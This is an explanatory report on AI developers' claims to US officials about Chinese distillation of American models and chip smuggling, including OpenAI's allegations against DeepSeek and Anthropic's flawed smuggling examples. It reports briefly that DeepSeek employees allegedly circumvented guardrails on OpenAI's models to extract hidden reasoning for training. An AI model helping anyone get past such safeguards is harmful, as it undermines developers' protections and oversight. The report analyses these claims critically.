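# AI developers' reports to US policymakers about Chinese distillation and chip smuggling

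## What are distillation and chip smuggling, and what can an AI developer know about them?

Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Chip smuggling is getting advanced AI chips into China without the licence that US law requires. Since January 2025, two American AI developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), have told US officials and congressional committees that Chinese companies distil American models without permission. Anthropic has also warned of smuggled chips.

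Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and both have policies they would like Washington to adopt. AI developers may report most readily when disclosure hurts a competitor and supports a policy they want. Whether they do is a separate question from whether their reports are true, because a company with selfish reasons to report something can still be right.

### How distillation works

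Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), while working at Google. A very large model, or a group of models that pool their predictions, makes fewer mistakes than a small model but costs too much to run for millions of users. So they trained the large model first, now called the teacher, and then trained a small one, the student, to imitate it.

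The student learns to imitate the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible answer. When the teacher classifies pictures, even the probabilities of the wrong answers carry information. In an example from Hinton and his co-authors, the teacher may assign a very low probability to a photograph of a BMW showing a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than the one for a carrot. A student trained only on the correct label, "BMW", would not learn from this example that cars resemble trucks more than vegetables.

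Unfortunately the small probabilities sit so close to zero that they hardly affect training. So the authors soften them, with this formula:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score that the teacher gives to option $i$, $q_i$ is the resulting probability, and $T$ is a number called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a language model has to complete "She parked the …" and scores three words: 8 for "car", 5 for "truck", and 0 for "carrot". At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. At $T=4$ they are about 62%, 29% and 8%. The order is the same, but the probabilities of the last two words are now large enough for the student to learn from.

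To train the student, the developer runs the teacher on a set of examples at a high temperature and records its probabilities. The developer then adjusts the student until its probabilities at the same temperature match the teacher's as closely as possible. If the correct answers are available, the developer also trains the student to predict them, but gives this objective less weight. Once trained, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

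Distillation works well. On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' teacher network made 67 errors, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the teacher, it made 74. In another run, they removed every 3 from the examples used for the transfer. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected one setting, a general bias against answering "3", which they tuned on the test set itself. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits.

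Developers sell outside customers access to their models through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection over which the customer's software sends a prompt and ordinarily receives only text, without these probabilities. The customer sees "car", while the 4.7% for "truck" stays on the developer's servers. The customer can still send a large number of prompts, store the answers and train a student to reproduce each one word by word. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, similarly describes present-day distillation as prompting one model for outputs that become training data for another. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

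Text alone is a poorer signal, so the distiller needs either more of it or richer text. A customer who sent the parking sentence a hundred times might see "truck" about five times, but would need some 3,000 attempts to expect a single "carrot". This is partly why scale matters so much in the accusations, and why Anthropic counts campaigns in exchanges, each made up of one prompt and its answer. Richer text helps because a page of worked reasoning teaches a student much more than a bare answer. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users, but Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, pointed out that the step-by-step answers users did see could be enough to help train a rival.

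A distiller can also use the teacher model to grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Human graders are slow and expensive, but a strong model with a written marking scheme can replace them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude this way. The student can learn from these scores without ever seeing text the teacher wrote, so comparing the two models' prose might reveal nothing.

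Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training, but the developer still has to do the rest. None of these methods gives it the teacher model itself. To get that, a thief has to break in or find an insider to obtain the file of trained parameters. Toner says this file is several terabytes for leading systems.

### What makes it unauthorised

AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Toner adds that academics commonly distil commercial models for research, which the industry largely accepts as long as nobody is building a competing product.

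OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each concluded that Chinese firms had broken their terms of service, because the firms intended to train competing models. Toner calls this a contractual violation. Anthropic also does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese developer with a Claude account breaks the rules whatever it uses the account for. Such developers therefore buy access from proxy services, resellers that pass on requests and hide their origin. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes a grey market of such proxies, known as "transfer stations". It also calls distillation itself a legitimate and useful technique.

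The same prompt can therefore be an ordinary purchase or a breach of contract, depending on who sends it and what they do with the answer. Public talk of "theft" and "attacks" suggests the law is more settled than it is. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports new legislation because it considers existing computer-fraud and trade-secret statutes probably inadequate against large-scale distillation. Toner says that rebuilding a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. A developer can, however, allege with some confidence that a customer broke a contract, often under a false name.

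### Chip controls, smuggling and renting

The rules on chips are legally binding, though they change often. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes them, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as restricting China's access to technology that would modernise its military.

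Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on the buyer as well as the destination. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), two trade lawyers, report guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS confirmed that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that this had been the rule since 2023. Sales that need a licence can still be approved. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that since January 2026 BIS has considered applications to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case, where it previously presumed refusal. One condition in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

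Smuggling means getting controlled chips into China without the required licence. For example, a shell company in a third country might order the chips, pose as the final user and send them on. The case is less clear when a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys chips and keeps them in Malaysia. That purchase still needs a licence, even though the chips never enter China. Quartz reports that the question behind the May guidance was whether some firms had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way without one.

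Engineers in China can also rent chips and use them over the internet, while the chips stay with their owner, such as a data-centre operator in Malaysia. No rule dealt directly with this until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which adds up the capacity of all the chips involved. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

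It is unclear whether the earlier renting was lawful. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the new rule in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and the word "loophole" suggests that the renting had been legal. Morrison Foerster, however, says the rule makes a series of "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of past arrangements. This matters for any warning from before November 2026, because a figure for "Chinese access to American chips" that counts smuggled and rented chips together combines a clear offence with something that many operators thought was allowed, or could at least argue was.

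### Who holds the evidence

The company that complains of distillation has the best evidence of it, because every exchange passes through its servers or a cloud partner's. Anthropic says it linked accounts to particular Chinese companies using internet addresses, the technical data attached to each request, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same actors. It also has the prompts. A request for careful data analysis that would look innocent on its own looks suspicious when hundreds of accounts acting together send tens of thousands of variations on it.

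The developer can report first-hand that suspicious traffic occurred. Its claims about who was behind the traffic, known as attribution, are weaker because they are inferences, and proxy services deliberately make those inferences harder. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. It is even harder to establish what happened to the answers afterwards, because the developer cannot see its rival's training data. When OpenAI's first allegations against DeepSeek surfaced in January 2025, Nolan noted that it could be difficult to prove what DeepSeek had done without the company's internal data.

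Outsiders can supply some of this information. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, none of them from an American developer's logs. The US government also has information, but it is not always clear how much of it is independent of the developers. A joint report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China relied on classified briefings but also on consultations with frontier AI developers. An official finding that agrees with a developer's claim may therefore be based partly on what that developer told the government.

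AI developers have much less direct evidence of chip smuggling than of distillation. Chip makers and resellers know whom they sold to, customs officers can open crates, prosecutors can obtain emails and bank records, and data-centre operators know who uses their machines. A company such as Anthropic buys or rents chips for itself and has no part in anyone else's shipments. It might hear things from suppliers, but it will mostly know what it has read, so its warnings about smuggling are second-hand and only as reliable as their original sources. Such a warning may still be right, and readers can check its source, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Anthropic's logs.

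### Who receives the reports, and whether anyone has to send them

Most of the reports went to a handful of offices. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, or CCP (the House China committee), holds hearings, investigates and makes policy recommendations. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified before the committee in April 2026, cites a memo on distillation that OpenAI had delivered to it that February. The Senate Banking Committee handles export-control legislation in the Senate. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president. Its director, Michael Kratsios, signed a memorandum on distillation in April 2026. The memorandum refers to information that the government itself holds, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Commerce Department, through BIS, can change the chip rules without waiting for Congress, so it is the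 most direct audience for anyone who wants tighter rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have come forward voluntarily. Toner names no federal duty to report distillation or smuggling, and in April 2026 described the country as lacking a federal regulatory framework for AI. The new BIS chip rule does impose duties, but on exporters, foundries and data centres, which must investigate their customers. The security agencies urge AI companies to share intelligence about distillation but do not require it. Some states now require developers to report certain safety incidents, but only those involving their own systems. Securities law or the terms of a government contract might require disclosure in a particular case.

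Toner objects to companies having the same freedom over information about how fast their models are advancing. They decide whether to share it, and do so when it is most convenient for them. Toner would like Congress to require more of this disclosure, and notes that little of it would reveal trade secrets.

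## What did OpenAI tell US officials about DeepSeek?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. Very few models did this at the time. The best known was OpenAI's o1, a paid product that had been fully released only a month earlier. R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. Investors in American markets panicked, partly over a claim that R1 had cost just $6 million to build. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* later pointed out that this sum covered only the final training run. Still, DeepSeek was giving away something close to OpenAI's best product, and within ten days the public heard that DeepSeek had copied it.

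### An accusation without details

David Sacks, President Trump's new White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Nolan reported on 29 January that Sacks said OpenAI had this evidence but did not describe it. It is unclear whether OpenAI had shown him records or only told him its conclusion.

OpenAI's spokesperson was more careful, telling Nolan that China-based companies and others were "constantly trying to distill" the leading American models. That statement does not name DeepSeek, and it describes only attempts, which may not have succeeded. When Nolan asked for evidence about DeepSeek, OpenAI declined to give any. The spokesperson added that OpenAI needed to work closely with the US government to protect its most capable models from "adversaries and competitors", either of which could describe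 DeepSeek.

Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, was the other company likely to have relevant information. OpenAI said the two companies had worked together to detect distillation attempts and close the accounts responsible. Bloomberg reported that they were now investigating whether DeepSeek had used distillation to help train R1. Sacks was therefore citing substantial evidence while the companies that held it were still investigating. They could already have had good evidence, but nobody outside the companies could tell how good it was.

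One public clue to distillation was that V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, often introduced itself as ChatGPT. Mahmood (2026) later told the House China committee, in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, that this showed how substantial the distillation had been. Anyone could check what V3 called itself by asking it, but the inference is less certain. People have pasted many ChatGPT conversations into public web pages, and a model trained on enough of them could pick up the name without anyone at DeepSeek sending OpenAI a prompt.

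### A submission that left distillation out

On 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent OSTP, the White House science office, 15 pages of proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan. He discussed DeepSeek by name and wrote about China's theft of intellectual property, but did not mention distillation. As examples of what China might steal, he listed model weights (the file of trained parameters) and chip designs, but not the answers that models give to paying customers.

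Lehane told OSTP that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law required the company to hand over user data. He also wrote that DeepSeek's models were more likely than others to explain identity fraud and intellectual property theft. His passage on DeepSeek linked to only one outside source, a blog post by security researchers at Cisco.

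Outsiders could check these claims, unlike anything in OpenAI's server logs, and the evidence for "state-controlled" is weak. A month later, the House Select Committee on the CCP, which had every reason to agree with that description, examined Chinese corporate records. It concluded that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, keeps effective control of the company through a majority stake in the partnership that officially owns 99% of it. The committee did find ties to the state. For example, DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou and has links to state-connected hardware distributors. Chinese law also gives the government power over any company in the country. But none of this amounts to state control as most readers of Lehane's submission would have understood the phrase.

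Lehane did not explain why he left distillation out of his submission to OSTP. He marked the document as free of confidential information, which would explain why it contains no account records, but not why it omits a subject that OpenAI's spokesperson had discussed with a reporter six weeks earlier. Perhaps the subject was awkward, though this is a guess. In the same submission, Lehane asked the government to protect AI developers' freedom to train on copyrighted work, and used DeepSeek's progress as a reason. A complaint that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs would have seemed inconsistent with that request. CyberScoop called OpenAI's accusation "ironic" for much the same reason, since authors and publishers were suing OpenAI over its own training data. The two disputes differ in law, because OpenAI's complaint rests on a contract and the lawsuits on copyright, but a reader at OSTP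 might not have distinguished them.

OpenAI had a receptive official audience here, but it criticized DeepSeek, its competitor, on grounds other than distillation. The omission suggests that OpenAI does not raise distillation every time doing so could hurt DeepSeek.

### The letter in *DeepSeek Unmasked*

The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published OpenAI's first detailed allegations on 16 April 2025, in a bipartisan report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The report's four main findings covered user data, censorship, distillation and chips. On distillation, the committee concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used the technique unlawfully to create its model. Several US industry leaders had told the committee in meetings that they had "high confidence" this had happened. OpenAI had also sent the committee a letter, and the report printed one paragraph of it.

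OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs". The hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o1 model would have been much better training material than the outputs ordinary customers could see. OpenAI did not describe the guardrails or say how much reasoning the employees had obtained.

OpenAI also wrote that the employees had used its models to grade other models' responses, and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI was well placed to make this allegation. A customer who wants a model to grade an answer has to send it the answer, usually with grading instructions, so OpenAI would have both in its records.

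OpenAI also said that R1's reasoning structures and phrase patterns matched the behaviour of its own models. Outsiders can download R1 and study its reasoning, but only OpenAI can compare it with o1's hidden reasoning. The committee printed no examples or measurements. Finally, OpenAI said that DeepSeek had "likely" also used leading open-source models to generate training data. OpenAI could not have seen this in its own logs, which may be why it hedged. The claim also suggests that OpenAI did not think DeepSeek had relied on OpenAI's models alone.

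In its letter, OpenAI wrote that reasoning outputs "can be used" for distillation, but it did not write that DeepSeek had put the extracted reasoning into R1's training data. The committee's finding depends on that additional step. The inference is natural because a competitor's employees have few other reasons to go to such trouble, and the similar phrasing gives it some support. But OpenAI could see only what left its own servers, and it did not claim to know more than that.

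The committee was less careful. It stated in its own voice, without giving a source, that DeepSeek personnel had "infiltrated" American models under aliases and had bought "dozens of accounts" through a sophisticated network of international banking channels. These details do not appear in the paragraph from OpenAI. CyberScoop took them to be information from industry leaders, which is plausible. They could have come from OpenAI, one of its American competitors, or several companies.

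Readers had almost no way to check any of this. The distillation chapter has two endnotes. One cites OpenAI's public terms of use, and the other cites the letter as "Document on file with the Select Committee". The public therefore does not know when OpenAI wrote the letter, who signed it or what else was in it. The printed paragraph also gives no dates for the activity, so readers cannot work out how long OpenAI took to tell the government after noticing it. The committee's chapter on chips, by contrast, cites Nvidia's financial filings, an analytics firm's estimates and named newspaper articles, all of which readers could look up.

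The committee also relayed OpenAI's remark that DeepSeek, rather than an American lab, was the first company to deploy a model replicating OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. This is weak evidence of copying, because a very capable team that worked out the method independently might also have been first.

The House Select Committee on the CCP stated the allegation with more certainty in its press release than in its report. The committee titled the report's chapter "DeepSeek's Potential Unauthorized Distillation of U.S. AI Models" and judged the distillation "highly likely". *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the press release from the same day, stated without qualification that DeepSeek's product "was trained using material unlawfully obtained from U.S. AI models". John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, said "we now know"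 it had exploited those models. The word "unlawfully" also went further than the evidence, because the only rules the committee cited in its distillation chapter were OpenAI's terms of use.

A year later, Mahmood told the committee that independent reporting had corroborated its conclusion. He cited Nolan's article, which reported what Sacks and OpenAI had said and noted that OpenAI would not provide details, and a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI's own inquiry. Neither article looks independent of OpenAI, so treating the company, the White House, Congress and the press as four sources would count OpenAI's evidence several times. The other industry leaders who spoke to the committee may have had their own evidence, but the committee did not name them or say what they had seen.

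### The February 2026 memo

OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026, in a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Reuters and Bloomberg obtained the memo, and Toner cited a copy on Bloomberg's servers in her Senate testimony that April. This time, outsiders could read OpenAI's argument directly instead of relying on a paragraph chosen by the committee.

The accusation in April 2025 was about how DeepSeek had built R1. OpenAI later told the committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on what OpenAI and other American developers had built, according to the Reuters story in The News. The Taipei Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story, reported that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had routed requests through third parties to hide their source, and that employees had written software to query American models and collect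 the answers automatically. OpenAI also pointed to networks of unauthorised resellers of its services.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 letter that "DeepSeek employees" had circumvented the guardrails, but in the later memo it wrote more cautiously that it had observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees". The caution was justified if the users were now hiding behind intermediaries, which make attribution harder.

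OpenAI also described the methods as more elaborate, and Mahmood quotes its phrase "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". In such a pipeline, a developer might have the stronger model write many worked answers, throw out the bad ones, and then grade the new model's attempts in place of human raters. OpenAI had already told the committee in 2025 that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for grading and filtering, though Mahmood presents the filtering and simulated feedback as recent developments, saying that attackers no longer just take training data. In the memo, OpenAI newly described these uses as parts of one process and alleged that others were doing similar things.

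Those others were "several major Chinese LLM providers" (companies that offer large language models) and some university research labs. OpenAI also reported some activity from Russia. The claim about other Chinese providers was the largest addition to the 2025 account, because it extended a complaint about one company to the industry. But the passage that Mahmood quotes doesn't name these providers, so they cannot defend themselves and outside researchers cannot compare their models with OpenAI's.

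On the same day, Google's threat intelligence team published a report on attempts to clone its Gemini models. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* noted that Google described the culprits as "commercially motivated" but did not single out any group. Google's report makes it more believable that American developers face such attempts in general, but it does not confirm that DeepSeek targeted OpenAI's models.

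OpenAI conceded in the memo that distillation has legitimate uses, but said that it objected to customers using its outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models". It also warned that when a developer copies a model's abilities through distillation, the safeguards are often lost, and people can then misuse the copy in high-risk areas. Some of a model's protection comes from training it to refuse dangerous requests, and a distiller who collects only useful answers will collect few refusals. Protection also comes from the company's monitoring of its users, which ends once people can run a model on their own machines. Outsiders can test whether the Chinese models are unsafe by sending them dangerous requests and counting the refusals, but this would not show whether distillation was the cause, since a developer that trained everything from scratch could also neglect safeguards.

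The safety argument gave Congress a reason to care about what might otherwise look like a breach of contract between two companies. This suited OpenAI, as did much of the memo, which also recommended government action. OpenAI had announced in January 2025 that it was detecting distillers and closing their accounts, but it now told Congress that they kept finding ways back in. The Taipei Times concluded that OpenAI's efforts had failed to eliminate the problem. A company that cared only about its image might have left this out, although admitting that it could not cope alone also strengthened OpenAI's case for government help.

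In the memo, OpenAI did not say how many accounts or exchanges were involved, or estimate how much of DeepSeek's training data had come from OpenAI's models. There are two rough figures for the earlier activity, but neither comes from a text that OpenAI has published. The committee had written of dozens of accounts. Mahmood, relying on DeepSeek's own R1 paper, thought its researchers had probably used "a few accounts" originally to create a few thousand samples. A few thousand well-chosen examples of reasoning might be enough to teach a capable model a style of working, but they would be a tiny part of everything it learned.

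OpenAI could presumably have counted the exchanges, since it had identified the accounts. Anthropic published such counts for its own models eleven days later, and Toner called its report the most detailed of those from the American companies. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to publish a count, since it could show distillers which of their accounts had escaped notice and would be too low if some of the traffic was well hidden. OpenAI may also have told the committee more in private. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, a reprint of Bloomberg's story, reports that OpenAI declined to comment on its memo.

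Moolenaar said Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models, "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". His committee had called this highly likely ten months earlier, but he now treated it as established and compared the new allegations to it. Toner told senators that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that it was not clear from public information how much this had helped them.

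### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the February memo. Reuters also got no immediate response from DeepSeek or from High-Flyer, the trading firm from which it grew. DeepSeek's most useful answer is in the supplementary material to its paper on R1, where it addressed the question of OpenAI's outputs. Nature published the paper in September 2025, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes.

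Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the relevant passage, which is about V3's base model, the starting point for R1. Developers make a base model by pre-training it to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it had collected contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model might therefore have learned from those models "indirectly". But DeepSeek said that it "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI during the cooldown, a phase near the end of pre-training when developers make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model and often use their best data. It said that all the data in this phase came from crawling the web.

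DeepSeek admits that its training data included OpenAI's text, but offers an innocent explanation of how it got there. The explanation would account for V3 calling itself ChatGPT, and perhaps for some of the similar phrasing that OpenAI noticed in R1.

DeepSeek's denial, however, covers only the intentional use of data from OpenAI during the cooldown, one phase of pre-training. OpenAI's main allegations concern extracted reasoning and the use of its models as graders. A developer would normally use both later, when turning a base model into a reasoning model. DeepSeek's statement and OpenAI's letter could therefore both be true.

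DeepSeek's researchers came closer to a direct answer during peer review, when they told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. If that is right, the inference that the House committee added to OpenAI's letter is wrong. The two companies' statements could still both be true, because DeepSeek employees could have extracted o1's reasoning to study it, or to compare their own model with it, without training R1 on it. The statement to the referees also doesn't settle the allegation that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to grade its own model's outputs, since grading doesn't involve copying reasoning examples.

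The paper also offers an alternative explanation for R1's abilities. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on math and programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that the models would learn on their own which steps lead to right answers. A simple program can check the answers to such problems, so no stronger model is needed as a teacher or grader. The method is less suited to essays or advice, which have no single correct answer, and an OpenAI model would have been much more useful for grading those.

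Deciding between these claims would require DeepSeek's training data for R1 and OpenAI's records of the suspicious accounts, neither of which is public. Stanford CRFM complains that DeepSeek's disclosure about V3 does not distinguish between pages DeepSeek crawled itself and datasets others had compiled, so an outsider cannot trace how the answers from OpenAI's models got into the training data.

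## What did Anthropic tell US officials about chip smuggling, and was it right?

Anthropic's warnings about chip smuggling are easier to check than OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek, because Anthropic cited published sources. Several of those sources do not support what Anthropic wrote, but its general claim that smugglers were getting large quantities of AI chips into China looks right. Prosecutors have since produced much better evidence for that claim than Anthropic did.

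### What Anthropic wrote

In late January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the model's success did not show that US chip controls had failed. The essay was written for the public, but Anthropic soon made much the same case to officials.

Amodei started from reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's "Hopper" chips, and warned that the reports might be wrong. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, the chips were a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. US rules had never allowed sales of the H100 to China, had allowed the H800 until October 2023, and still allowed the H20. Amodei reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled, and he thought it very likely that some of its chips had been. He acknowledged that Nvidia had called DeepSeek's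 advances "fully export control compliant". His reasoning assumes that the chips were in China, because DeepSeek would not have needed smugglers if it was renting H100s in another country.

Amodei brought up smuggling mainly to play it down. He wrote that the controls were meant to stop China from getting millions of chips, not a few tens of thousands. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to move. He thought DeepSeek's mix of chips suggested that the controls were working, because otherwise it would have had only H100s.

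On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent OSTP its proposals for the AI Action Plan, a week before Lehane sent OpenAI's. Anthropic described smuggling as a risk and suggested ways to reduce it, but gave no cases or figures. Its first-hand evidence about DeepSeek concerned safety. It had tested R1 and found that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's intent was clearly malicious.

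Anthropic's most detailed warning about chip smuggling came in its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published this rule in January 2025 to sort countries into three tiers and limit how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and tighten it, and explained why in a letter to the Commerce Department dated 29 April, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The next day it published a summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which listed smuggling as "a major threat". The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, shortly before companies would have had to comply.

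In January, Amodei had treated the smuggling as limited, but Anthropic now told the Commerce Department that the controls were "increasingly coming under strain" and that leading Chinese labs had been "forced to stockpile and smuggle" American chips. For the second claim it again relied on SemiAnalysis, but left out Amodei's warning that the reports might be wrong. The two positions are compatible, since Amodei had also wanted the government to close loopholes. Still, Anthropic described smuggling as more serious when it wanted stricter controls than when it was defending the existing ones.

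Anthropic also gave different accounts of where DeepSeek got its chips. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs like DeepSeek had made their progress with chips obtained before the controls took effect. In the letter, it mentioned both those chips and an alleged $390 million scheme to supply DeepSeek with more.

Anthropic continued its campaign after the rule was withdrawn. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed much of it but called strict export controls a crucial next step.

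### The baby bump and the lobsters

Anthropic told the Commerce Department that smugglers had used "creative methods to circumvent export controls". It gave two examples: they had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps, and packed GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip most AI developers use for training) alongside live lobsters. Its footnotes cite articles in the technology publications WCCF Tech and PC Magazine. Both stories are true, but neither is about AI chips.

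The first took place on 25 November 2022, when a woman crossed from Macau into the mainland Chinese city of Zhuhai. According to Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022), she told a customs officer that she was five or six months pregnant, but the officer thought she looked further along. She was carrying 202 processors and nine smartphones under a false belly. Liu, in *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*, judged from a photograph that the processors were Intel's Alder Lake models, which people buy for gaming PCs. Anthropic could have known this from its own footnote, which cites an article with "Intel Alder Lake CPUs" in the title.

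Washington had introduced its AI chip controls seven weeks earlier. Gregory Allen testified to the House science committee that they restricted chips above certain thresholds for total processing power and for interconnect speed, meaning how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Desktop processors fall far below these thresholds. The officers who stopped the woman were Chinese, and had no reason to enforce an American embargo against their own country. She was probably trying to avoid tax. Tyson, in *Smuggler Nabbed with 306 CPUs Stuffed in Girdle*, mentions her case alongside several similar ones, and notes that mainland China normally charges 13% value-added tax on consumer goods while Macau charges none.

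On 28 April 2023, Hong Kong customs officers stopped a private car leaving the city at the Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macao Bridge. The car was supposed to be empty, but they found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 graphics cards in the boot (Hong Kong Customs, 2023). They valued the goods at about HK$600,000 (roughly $76,500) and arrested two men.

PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* identified the cards as Nvidia Quadro K2200s, a 2014 model that sold for $160, so all 70 would have cost $11,200 at that price. Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* described them as older, entry-level cards with 4 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. The Quadros were almost a decade old, and no AI developer would have wanted to train a large model on them.

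Within a week of the submission, Combs, a journalist at The National, followed Anthropic's footnotes to their sources. In *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip debate*, Combs found that the hardware in both cases was far less powerful than AI chips. The two anecdotes are therefore not evidence that smugglers were evading the AI chip controls.

### "Tall tales"

Nvidia objected at once, but for a different reason. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who mocked the idea that people could smuggle "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in baby bumps or alongside lobsters. The spokesperson also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

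Nvidia had a point about size, since an AI server weighs too much for anyone to wear. Combs noted that one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems is about as big as a car. But Anthropic had written only about processors and GPUs, and customs officers had found both. Anthropic's mistake was to present them as export-controlled goods. Nvidia could easily have pointed this out, especially as the cards found with the lobsters were apparently its own product, but it suggested instead that the stories were made up.

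Nvidia also had a lot of money at stake. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that American chip companies were already losing their place in China, the world's largest market, and that the Diffusion Rule would force them to "retreat from the rest of the world." Both companies were therefore arguing for their own commercial interests, and both got the facts partly wrong.

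In reply, Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company". The spokesperson did not mention the baby bump or the lobsters, but stood by the submission and referred to the "well-documented issue of shell companies, smuggling, and other illegal loopholes".

### The larger cases in the letter

Anthropic also described two bigger cases badly in the same passage of its letter, but the argument over lobsters drew attention away from them.

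Anthropic wrote that a South Korean company had helped send 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China between August 2020 and August 2023. *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, the Tom's Hardware article in Anthropic's footnote, identifies them as converters, which turn analogue signals into digital ones. They were worth about $226 each, about a hundredth as much as the H100 AI chips in the same letter, which Anthropic priced at about $40 million for 1,700, or $23,500 each.

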